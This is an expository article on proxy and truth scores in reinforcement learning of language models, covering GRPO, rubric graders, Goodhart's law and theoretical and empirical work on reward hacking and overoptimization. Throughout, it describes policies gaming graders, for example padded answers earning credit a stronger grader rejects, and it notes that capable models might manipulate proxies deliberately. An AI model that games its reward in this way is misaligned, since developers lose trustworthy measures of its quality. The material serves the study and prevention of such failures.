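# Proxy Reward and Graded Truth in Judging Models Trained by Reinforcement Learning

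## The two scores and what each measures

In reinforcement learning, a model produces output, a grader gives the output a numerical score, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring output more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after training the model to predict text. They use it to improve abilities such as mathematics, programming, instruction following and answering medical questions.

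Reinforcement learning needs a number for every response, but nobody has a formula for the right number for most of what developers want. Developers therefore train on a substitute that a computer can produce quickly, the *proxy score*. They occasionally check the model against a better measurement that they keep out of training, the *truth score*. The two scores often rise together at first, but later the proxy score may keep rising while the truth score stalls or falls. Whoever judges the model must then decide which score to rely on.

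### One step of training

Each training step begins with a prompt, such as a question about a patient. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* because it is formally a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The training program draws several responses to the prompt from the policy, and a *grader* scores each one. The grader can be a short program, a neural network that has learned to score text, a language model instructed to mark answers, or a person. An update then changes the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. The program repeats this over thousands of prompts and periodically saves a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*.

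Most of the recent experiments on proxy and truth scores use one particular update, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. GRPO compares each response only with the others drawn for the same prompt. If the grader gives a group of $G$ responses the scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, response $i$ receives the *advantage*

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

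A positive advantage makes every token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one) more probable, and a negative advantage makes it less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability far in a single update. PPO, the older method GRPO is based on, gets its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the policy and trained alongside it to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory the second network would need. However, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO runs often draw far more responses per prompt than runs with other methods, because the advantage has meaning only within the group. The *DeepSeekMath* run drew 64 per question.

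Adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't change the formula's result, because the mean rises by that amount too. If every response gets the same score, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *DeepSeekMath* notes that its own method and related ones treat the reward signal as fully reliable, although nobody can guarantee that it is on very complex tasks.

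Many training runs add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the starting model. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is an average over the responses that the policy produces: for each one, take the policy's probability divided by the reference policy's, and then the logarithm. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the starting model would rarely have given. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO puts it into the loss, the quantity that the update minimises, so that the advantages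 remain a pure comparison of scores.

The strength of the penalty, $\beta$, varies between studies. *DeepSeekMath* set it at 0.04, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) set it at 0.01. At either value, the penalty only limits how far the policy moves and contains no information about which changes are improvements.

### Objective, proxy score and truth score

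The *objective* is what the developers want from the model, which they may never fully write down. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), represents it as a function $r^\star(x,y)$ that nobody observes. Developers build the proxy score, $\tilde r(x,y)$, from human annotations, labels by other AI systems, or programmatic checks. The survey calls a proxy misspecified if it fails to preserve the objective's ranking of responses. This definition suits GRPO well because adding the same constant to every score does not change the update.

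The truth score is a third quantity, the best available estimate of $r^\star$, usually graded on several criteria. Papers often use the same name, such as "gold" or "ground truth" reward, for both the truth score and the objective. This is harmless in a theoretical model, where the theorist can stipulate $r^\star$, but an experimenter has to estimate it, and the estimate has its own errors.

Developers seldom train on the truth score itself, most obviously because it would take too much grading. The medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues had 12,519 training prompts, with 16 responses to each and five passes through the data, or about a million responses. The rubrics in a sample of 500 prompts averaged about 26 criteria. At that rate, one run needs about 26 million verdicts, and no update can be made until its share of them is ready. The researchers used a single model per run for this grading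 and used their stronger graders only on 300 test prompts at each checkpoint, every 25 steps. Human experts are scarcer still. For comparison with human judgment, the study had about 3,200 expert verdicts in medicine and about as many in science.

Some obstacles to accurate grading would remain even with more money. An open-ended medical question has no answer key for a program to use, and Wang and colleagues describe true human preferences as noisy and hard to observe as well as expensive. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that developers can rarely specify a reward that captures the intended behaviour exactly, even in programming and mathematics, which have a reputation for certainty. In programming, the usual proxy is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the model's code and compare the results with the expected ones, but no set of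 tests covers everything. In mathematics, a checker compares the final answer with a key, but it generally ignores the intermediate steps and sometimes misreads the answer.

The standard proxy for conversation and advice has been a learned reward model. People mark the better response in many thousands of pairs. A network learns from these choices to give each response a single score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which response a person would prefer. Some developers have an AI system do the marking, and the reward model then misses the flaws that system misses. When a good answer has to meet several requirements, developers can write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and have a cheap language model score each response against it.

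Truth scores vary considerably in reliability. The most reliable come from exact computation, which few tasks allow. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar V and Gandhudi (2026) turned sets of formal rules into exact scoring programs and trained models against graders they had degraded in seven ways. They also scored every training response with the exact program. In fields such as medicine, expert grading comes closest to the objective, but it is available only in small amounts.

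A *reference panel*, which combines the verdicts of several stronger graders, can mark far more. Mahmoud and colleagues used three models from different developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and took their unanimous verdict on each criterion. Both scores in that study use the same prompts, responses, rubrics and formula, so any gap between them comes from the graders. The researchers call the panel "a stronger reference, not ground truth". A robot can fully satisfy a test of the final state and still fail at the task. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) recommends the same arrangement for robots, scoring each run at every checkpoint once with the training grader and once with a panel not used to train the policy.

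A test can also use criteria that the model was not trained on. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on medical rubrics written by a language model, then tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. But the same model, gpt-4o-mini, graded the answers in both training and the test, so any mistake it makes consistently would inflate both scores.

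### The weighted rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* is also the source of rubric training as later experiments practise it. Rubrics already served to evaluate finished models. Gunjal and colleagues made them the reward. For each prompt a strong language model reads a reference answer and writes between 7 and 20 criteria with weights. During training gpt-4o-mini decides for each criterion $j$ whether the response meets it ($c_j=1$) or not ($c_j=0$), and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

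$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

An *aggregation* is a rule that combines separate verdicts into one number, and this weighted average is the simplest of several. The older practice of rewarding a checkable answer is a special case of rubric training with a single criterion of weight 1, such as "the final answer matches the key".

On HealthBench, the best variant in the paper scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than training on a single overall mark from 1 to 10 given without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7 percent. The GPQA-Diamond gain is firmer evidence because it is measured against an answer key, while the HealthBench gain depends on the training grader's opinion. In the best variant, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of using the formula above.

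Negative weights can push a score above full marks. One sample rubric in the paper is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The criteria cover the calculation (weight 5), a safe dose of about 150 mEq (5), the reason for correcting only partially (4), the worked steps (3), accurate use of the patient's data (3) and the meaning of the base deficit (2). A seventh criterion, with weight −1, is met when the response fails to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection. If these weights are put directly into the formula, they sum to 21, so a response that meets the six positive criteria and mentions the risks scores 22/21, while one that meets all seven criteria scores exactly 1. In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues avoided this problem by rewording faults as desirable qualities ("The response avoids misinformation")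 with positive weights.

The formula in Mahmoud and colleagues handles negative weights directly. Write $g_k=1$ if the grader finds that criterion $k$ holds for the response, and $g_k=0$ if not. Then

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

The first sum gives a response credit for the virtues it has and the second for the faults it avoids, and the result always lies between 0 and 1. For the bicarbonate question the denominator is 23. The faultless response scores 1, and the one that omits the risks scores 22/23, or about 0.96. This formula is also odd, since a response can earn credit for avoiding a fault it had no chance to commit. All the weights in the datasets of Mahmoud and colleagues were positive, so the second sum did not affect their results.

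### An invented example

In an invented example, the prompt asks how to get a red wine stain out of a wool jumper, and the rubric has five criteria of equal weight. The policy gives two answers. The plain answer takes three sentences to recommend blotting the stain, rinsing with cold water and drying the jumper flat. The padded answer is a page long. It recommends using a wool detergent and drying the jumper flat, and the rest is advice to "treat the stain gently", to choose "an appropriate water temperature" and to "take care with delicate fabrics".

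| Criterion | Padded answer, training grader | Padded answer, stronger grader | Plain answer, both graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to blot, not rub | met | not met | met |
| Says to use cold water | met | not met | met |
| Names a cleaner safe for wool | met | met | not met |
| Says to test a hidden patch first | met | not met | not met |
| Says to dry the jumper flat | met | met | met |
| **Score** | **5/5 = 1.0** | **2/5 = 0.4** | **3/5 = 0.6** |

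The training grader accepted three vague phrases as the specific instructions the rubric asks for. Each of these is an *overclaim*, a criterion that the training grader marks as met and a stronger grader rejects. The two graders agree completely about the plain answer, but they still rank the answers in opposite orders.

If these two answers form a whole GRPO group, the training grader's scores have mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.2 (dividing by the number of answers), so the padded answer gets an advantage of +1 and the plain one −1. The stronger grader's scores have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, so the padded answer would get −1 and the plain one +1. The policy therefore receives the exact opposite of the update that the stronger grader would have produced, even though the group's average proxy score of 0.8 looks healthy.

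### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A related term in machine learning is *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy score in ways that do not serve the objective or that damage it. The term became common after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it among five practical research problems. Researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute had already described an example in 1998. They rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for heading towards a goal but did not penalise it for heading away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Goodhart's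 law also explains why developers cannot solve the problem by using the truth score in training, since the score becomes a proxy once the policy trains on it.

### Generous, wrong and exploited graders

A proxy can score responses too high, it can rank them wrongly, or the model can learn to exploit it during training. These faults need different fixes, but a high proxy score alone doesn't distinguish them.

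Suppose a grader credits every response with one criterion too many. Its training curve will overstate the model's quality, but the ranking within each group stays the same, and so does the GRPO update. This no longer holds once all the responses have full marks, because the advantages are then zero. Real graders are probably seldom so evenly generous. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders with the majority vote of their panel. One candidate, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly credited a criterion in 37.1 percent of its verdicts on medical answers and wrongly refused one in 1.0 percent. These percentages don't show whether the extra credit goes to all answers alike or mostly to padded ones, which matters more for training than the amount of extra credit.

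A grader's *selection error* is the probability that it prefers the worse of two responses whose true scores differ. Shang and colleagues discuss the opposite measure, ranking accuracy, which is the share of test examples in which the response known to be better gets a higher proxy score than every alternative. Measuring either requires only a set of responses and labels for which are better, so it can be done before any training. The jumper grader would rank its one pair wrongly. Misranking does not always harm training, however. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that wrong scores on responses the policy almost never produces have a negligible effect.

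As training proceeds, the policy produces more of the responses that the grader overrates, so the grader's error rate rises even though the grader itself has not changed. *No Free Checker* describes how, for robot graders, the reported gain becomes an overestimate and the calibration that held at the grader's release stops holding. A single comparison at the end of training cannot distinguish this from a grader that was just as wrong at the start, so Mahmoud and colleagues compare successive checkpoints. They take the criteria that the training grader credits now but did not credit 25 steps earlier, and compute the weighted share of these that all three panel members reject. If the share is high but flat, the grader probably had the same fault throughout. A rising share is consistent with a policy that is learning to exploit the fault, but it could also mean that real improvements have run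 out and chance errors make up more of the new credits.

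## Why optimising a proxy pulls it away from the objective

Choosing responses by an imperfect proxy score makes that score overstate their quality, even when the grader has no bias and the policy exploits nothing. Whether the truth score lags behind the proxy score or falls depends on the grader's errors and on which responses training makes more likely.

### Selection with well-behaved errors

Suppose each response has a truth score $V$ drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The grader reports a proxy score $U=V+X$, where the error $X$ is also standard normal and independent of $V$. We draw 100 responses and keep the one with the highest $U$.

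The sum of two independent standard normal variables has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the winner's proxy score averages $2.51\times\sqrt2\approx3.55$. Its truth score follows from a symmetry. $V$ and $X$ have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so for any given value $u$ of the sum their expected values are equal. They also add up to $u$, and therefore

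$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{u}{2}$$

The winner's truth score averages about 1.77, and the other half of its proxy score is luck.

| Responses drawn | Winner's expected proxy score | Winner's expected truth score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The gap widens with every row, but the truth score keeps rising. Selecting by the truth score would have given 2.51 at 100 responses, so this noisy grader achieves about 71 percent of the possible gain. A worse grader makes the gain smaller but not negative. If the proxy and truth scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.2, the response with the highest proxy score out of 100 has an expected truth score of 0.50.

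Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The normal example is the regressional variant, which they consider unavoidable for any inexact measure, because selecting on the measure also selects on its noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, describes this variant as apparently the easiest to beat, because an evaluator can correct for it with Bayes' rule. In the normal example, the correction is to halve every score. This improves the estimates but doesn't change the ranking, so the same response wins. A widening gap between the two scores is therefore not by itself a reason to stop training.

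### Rare, large errors

The simplest way to make the truth score fall in this example is to change the shape of the error. Suppose that a parsing fault adds 10 points to one response in a hundred, at random, on top of the normal error. Ten responses seldom include a faulty score, and the best of ten has an expected truth score of about 0.99. A hundred responses include at least one about 63 percent of the time, and a response with a faulty score then wins, so the expected truth score drops to about 0.77. With 1,000 responses, around ten have faulty scores, and selection among those raises the expected truth score to about 1.06.

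The recovery happens only because all the faults have the same size. If a larger and rarer error is always possible, the recovery may not happen. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this case using *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$. When a sum of such variables is very large, it is usually because one term is extreme.

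They prove two results about keeping only responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, both assuming that the error is independent of the truth score. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense and the truth score has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected truth score back to that of unselected responses. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and the truth score has no upper limit, the expected truth score grows without bound as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and objective. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm.

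One might hope that the KL penalty prevents this by keeping the policy near the starting model. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores it may not. For any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, there is a policy that reaches the target within the budget. The construction gives a little extra probability to the far tail. Suppose that under the starting model the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A new policy produces errors above 1,000 in one response out of 200, which raises the average by at least about 5. The KL cost is roughly

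$$\frac{1}{200}\log\frac{1/200}{10^{-9}}\approx0.08$$

in natural-logarithm units (nats). Moving the threshold further out makes the same gain cheaper still. With a standard normal error, by contrast, no policy can raise the average by 5 for less than 12.5 nats.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may never reach them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely move the model far from its starting point. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for high-scoring text. Giving the best string they found a probability of 1 percent would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03. These results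 are reassuring about those two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

Rubric scores of the kind described earlier run from 0 to 1, so they can't have heavy tails. When the truth score falls during rubric training, the most likely cause is therefore that the assumption of independence fails. Kwa and colleagues reach the same view about learned reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had found that truth scores fell under continued optimisation, which light-tailed, independent errors could not have produced.

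An example adapted from a footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows how little the grader's errors need to depend on the truth score for optimisation to go wrong. The truth score is standard normal. The grader scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but for mediocre responses, those with a truth score between −1 and 1, it makes errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails, yet most of the highest proxy scores go to mediocre responses with large positive errors. Raising the proxy cut-off from 1 to 3 lowers the expected truth score of the responses above it from 0.74 to 0.34. As the cut-off rises without limit, the expected truth score approaches 1, because the remaining responces come from the top of the mediocre band. The footnote gives the limit as zero, but with either limit the expected truth score no longer grows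 without bound.

### Attributes that the proxy omits

A grader that is accurate about everything it checks can still mislead if it doesn't check everything that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with $L$ attributes that people value and a proxy that rewards only $J<L$ of them. They prove that if the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in its attributes, and optimisation converges, then every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The result depends on scarcity, meaning that more of one attribute must eventually mean less of another. The model assumes decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) note in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*.

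Suppose answers are limited to ten sentences, and the rubric rewards the number $a$ of sentences that give instructions. Readers also value the number $c$ that give warnings, and the truth score is $\sqrt a+\sqrt c$. The starting policy writes two instructions, four warnings and four sentences of filler, for a truth score of 3.41. Training first turns the filler into instructions, which raises the truth score to 4.45, and at this stage the proxy looks excellent. After that, the policy can add instructions only by replacing warnings. When the answer consists of ten instructions, the proxy score is at its maximum and the truth score is 3.16, lower than before training. The truth score started to fall because the policy ran out of filler, not because the rubric or its grader changed.

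### Relationships that break under pressure

The missing warnings are close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call *extremal* Goodhart, in which selection pushes a system into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In their example, wind-speed instruments read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits, so a formula that predicts damage from the readings works well in ordinary weather but fails in a hurricane. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. One can estimate noise within the familiar range from data in that range, but a change outside it is much harder to anticipate. Each training update makes a policy produce responses that were rarer before, so training continually moves the policy outside the familiar range.

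In the *causal* variant, the measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Gao and colleagues use answer length as their example. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to reward length. Training then makes answers longer without adding information.

The *adversarial* variant requires a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant give the supposedly historical example of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture this variant because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that their measured curves might not hold for models that could. Reward hacking doesn't require deliberate manipulation, since an update rule that follows the score is enough to produce it in the ten-sentence example.

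### Can any proxy be safe to optimise?

Skalse and colleagues ask how good a proxy would have to be to rule out all of this. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the set under consideration such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Otherwise it is unhackable, and no improvement in the proxy can lower the truth.

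Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it gives nothing for the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (true score 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true score 2).

The robot's policy is a plain list of rooms, but a language model's policy assigns probabilities, which makes safety much harder to achieve. Skalse and colleagues consider environments with finitely many situations and actions, and sets of policies that contain an open set, meaning roughly that they have volume. They prove that two reward functions can be unhackable on such a set only if they rank all its policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. The set of all stochastic policies has volume, and so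 does the set of all policies that come within some margin of the best proxy score, so discarding poor policies doesn't help.

A proxy can rank every response correctly and still fail the condition. Suppose three responses have truth scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, and proxy scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. One policy always gives the middle response, and another gives the best response 55 percent of the time and the worst 45 percent. The second policy has the higher expected proxy score (0.55 against 0.5) but the lower expected truth score (0.55 against 0.6). Expected reward is a linear function of the response probabilities. Over a region with volume, two linear functions agree on every comparison only if one is a positively rescaled and shifted copy of the other.

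Restricting the policies to a finite list removes the obstacle. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function then forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Their proof gradually rotates one reward function until it reverses the ranking of two policies. Just before the reversal, the two policies tie, and a tie doesn't count as a disagreement. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies' *visit counts* must not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts record how often it is expected to take each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. If all the policies' counts lie on one line, two non-constant reward functions can only agree completely or disagree completely, with no tie in between.

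Neither case exactly describes a neural network. It has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and continuations, so the policies it can express have no volume in the space of all policies, but there are infinitely many of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests what to expect with a local result that two expected rewards conflict if some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. By the same reasoning, some small change to a network's parameters raises the proxy and lowers the truth unless the directions of steepest improvement for the two coincide exactly.

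For practical purposes, then, every proxy is hackable, but Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high truth score as a failure, although training on the proxy would be unlikely to find it. Whether hacking occurs in an actual run depends on the direction that training takes.

### Why the truth score turns

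For example, a prompt might have three possible answers. The proxy scores are 1 for a padded answer, 0.8 for a precise one and 0 for an off-topic one. The truth scores are 0.5, 1 and 0. The policy starts with equal probabilities for the three answers, and training shifts them in the direction that raises the expected proxy score fastest.

| Stage | Padded | Precise | Off-topic | Expected proxy | Expected truth |
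|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Off-topic answer gone | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The possible policies form a triangle with one answer at each corner. Each reward function corresponds to a direction across the triangle, and the directions for the proxy and the truth score are about 41 degrees apart. While the policy is inside the triangle, it can follow the proxy's direction exactly, and the truth score also rises because the angle is less than 90 degrees. When the probability of the off-topic answer reaches zero, the policy hits an edge and can only move along it towards the padded answer. That direction is 120 degrees from the truth score's, so the truth score falls.

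Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use this geometry to explain why the truth score rises and then falls, and they derive a stopping rule from it. If a developer knows only that the truth's direction lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's, a step is certain to raise the truth score when its angle to the proxy's direction is less than $90^\circ-\theta$. In the example, this limit is 49 degrees. The path inside the triangle is at 0 degrees to the proxy's direction and the path along the edge is at 79 degrees, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the truth score peaks.

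The rule is cautious because it guards against every truth function within the angle, so it will often stop a run that would have kept improving. It also assumes that we can bound $\theta$, which requires information about the truth score. And language-model training doesn't follow the steepest path through the space of all policies.

A more direct test looks at one update at a time. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, suppose that a small update changes each response's probability in proportion to that probability times its proxy advantage, which here is its proxy score minus the average for the prompt. Multiplying the changes by the truth scores and adding them up gives

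$$\Delta J_{\text{truth}}\approx\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[A_{\text{proxy}}(x,y)\,A_{\text{truth}}(x,y)\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and the average runs over prompts and over responses from the current policy. The truth score rises if this average product, the inner product of the two sets of advantages, is positive. In the wool-jumper example the advantages were +1 and −1 under one grader and −1 and +1 under the other, so their average product is −1 and the update does harm.

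For the padded, precise and off-topic answers, the average product falls from +0.13 at the start to −0.02 when the policy reaches the edge. The answers' scores stay the same, but the policy stops producing the off-topic answer, which both graders rejected, and the graders disagree on the other two. A proxy can therefore correlate well with the truth across the starting model's responses because of bad responses that training soon eliminates.

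Ye and Benton tracked this during real training, using a stronger language model in place of the human expert. In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 supplied the truth scores. The correlation between the two sets of advantages fell as training proceeded. It didn't reliably predict changes in the truth score, which sometimes fell in later rounds while the correlation was still positive. One possible reason is that the formula treats each response's probability as separately adjustable, while an update to a network's parameters affects many responses at once. Another is that the correlation divides each prompt's product by the spread of its scores, so many prompts with slight agreement can outweigh a few with large disagreement. Measuring the correlation cleanly took on the order of a thousand truth-scored responses.

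### How far a correlation can be trusted

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) begins by arguing that earlier definitions of reward hacking are too strict or fail to capture the problem. Requiring a proxy to be unhackable rules out nearly every proxy anyone would use. Other theorists require the proxy to stay within a fixed distance of the true reward, but even a small error can do great damage.

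*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a goal with a large reward $M$, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy reward matches the true reward, except that it also gives $M/20$ at a stepping stone on the way to the goal. Staying on the stepping stone forever yields $M/20$ at every step, which is more than the long-run average from pursuing the goal, so a policy that maximises the average proxy reward stays there.

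*Correlated Proxies* calls a proxy reasonable if it correlates positively with the truth under the reference policy. This matches how developers choose proxies in practice, since they check them against behaviour they have already seen. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower truth score than the reference policy.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure both scores in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let $r>0$ be their correlation there. The proxy then equals $r$ times the truth plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a leftover error that has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the truth. Moving to a new policy $\pi$ can shift the average of that error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where

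$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies. Rearranging gives

$$\text{truth gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

A gain in the proxy is trustworthy as long as it exceeds what the leftover error could have contributed.

The argument for using a chi-squared penalty instead of a KL penalty is that rare responses affect the two very differently. KL uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared uses its square. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that produced enormous errors in one response out of 200 had a KL divergence of less than 0.1 but a chi-squared divergence of about 25,000, so a chi-squared penalty of any ordinary strength would have ruled it out.

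The guarantee holds only while the policy stays fairly close to its starting point. With $r=0.5$, a policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy score must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 1, and the bound rules out a fall in the truth score for such a policy only up to a divergence of 1.33. Beyond that, the truth score may well keep rising, but the correlation measured at the start no longer guarantees that it won't fall.

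### Errors that do no harm

In all these results, disagreement between proxy and truth is a danger. Shang and colleagues reach a more mixed conclusion by examining which responses gain probability during training. They analyse a simplified case with a single prompt, exact rather than sampled gradients, and a *linear softmax* policy, in which each response has a fixed list of features and its probability depends on a weighted sum of them.

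| Error in the proxy score | Effect on the truth score |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: training can end on the bad response |
| A bad but common response scores above the policy's starting average, though below the best response | Harmful: training can stall there |
| A response has a wrong score below the policy's starting average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best response |
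| A response that the starting policy almost never gives has a wrong score | Harmless for a limited amount of training |
| A mediocre but common response scores too low | Can be helpful: training no longer stalls there |

Some grading errors help because of how the policy is updated. In the simplest version of the model, training pushes a response up at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose that the best response has a truth score of 1 and a starting probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a truth score of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3, and all the others score −1. If the policy trains on the truth score, the mediocre response is initially pushed up about 26 times as fast as the best one. The policy soon gives the mediocre response almost all the probability, and moving to the best one then takes a long time because updates become tiny when nearly every response is the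 same. A grader that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 prevents this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response starts out rare enough.

Partial credit in a rubric can cause the same kind of stalling. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model was much more likely at the start to follow one instruction than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two were about equally hard, either reward tended to work. However, all-or-nothing rewards work only if the model occasionally succeeds from the start.

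This work and the hackability theorems address different questions. A proxy that ranks two policies in the wrong order is hackable even if training never goes near either of them, and a proxy that ranks all policies correctly can still make training slow. However, a very long run can still bring out an exploit that the starting model almost never produced, because the starting probability that counts as negligible in the proof shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

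Shang and colleagues also tested whether the categories help to choose a reward model before training. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the truth score. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the resulting gains in truth score poorly. A revised measure, which ignores misrankings when all the worse responses score below the policy's average, usually did better, but its correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

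## How the two scores move when the training grader is weak

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI used learned reward models to measure how the truth score rises and then falls as a policy trains against a weak grader. In 2026, several groups found much the same pattern with language models that grade against rubrics.

### A reward model in the place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treats its scores as the truth, because collecting enough human labels to produce curves smooth enough to fit with a formula would have cost too much. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The paper then trains smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels and uses each one as a proxy.

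They raised the proxy score in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, which leaves the starting model unchanged, draws $n$ responses from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n also moves the output away from what the starting model would normally give, by a KL divergence of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

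Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and $R$ for the gain in truth score over the starting model, in standard deviations. Gao and colleagues found that these two formulas fitted their data well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

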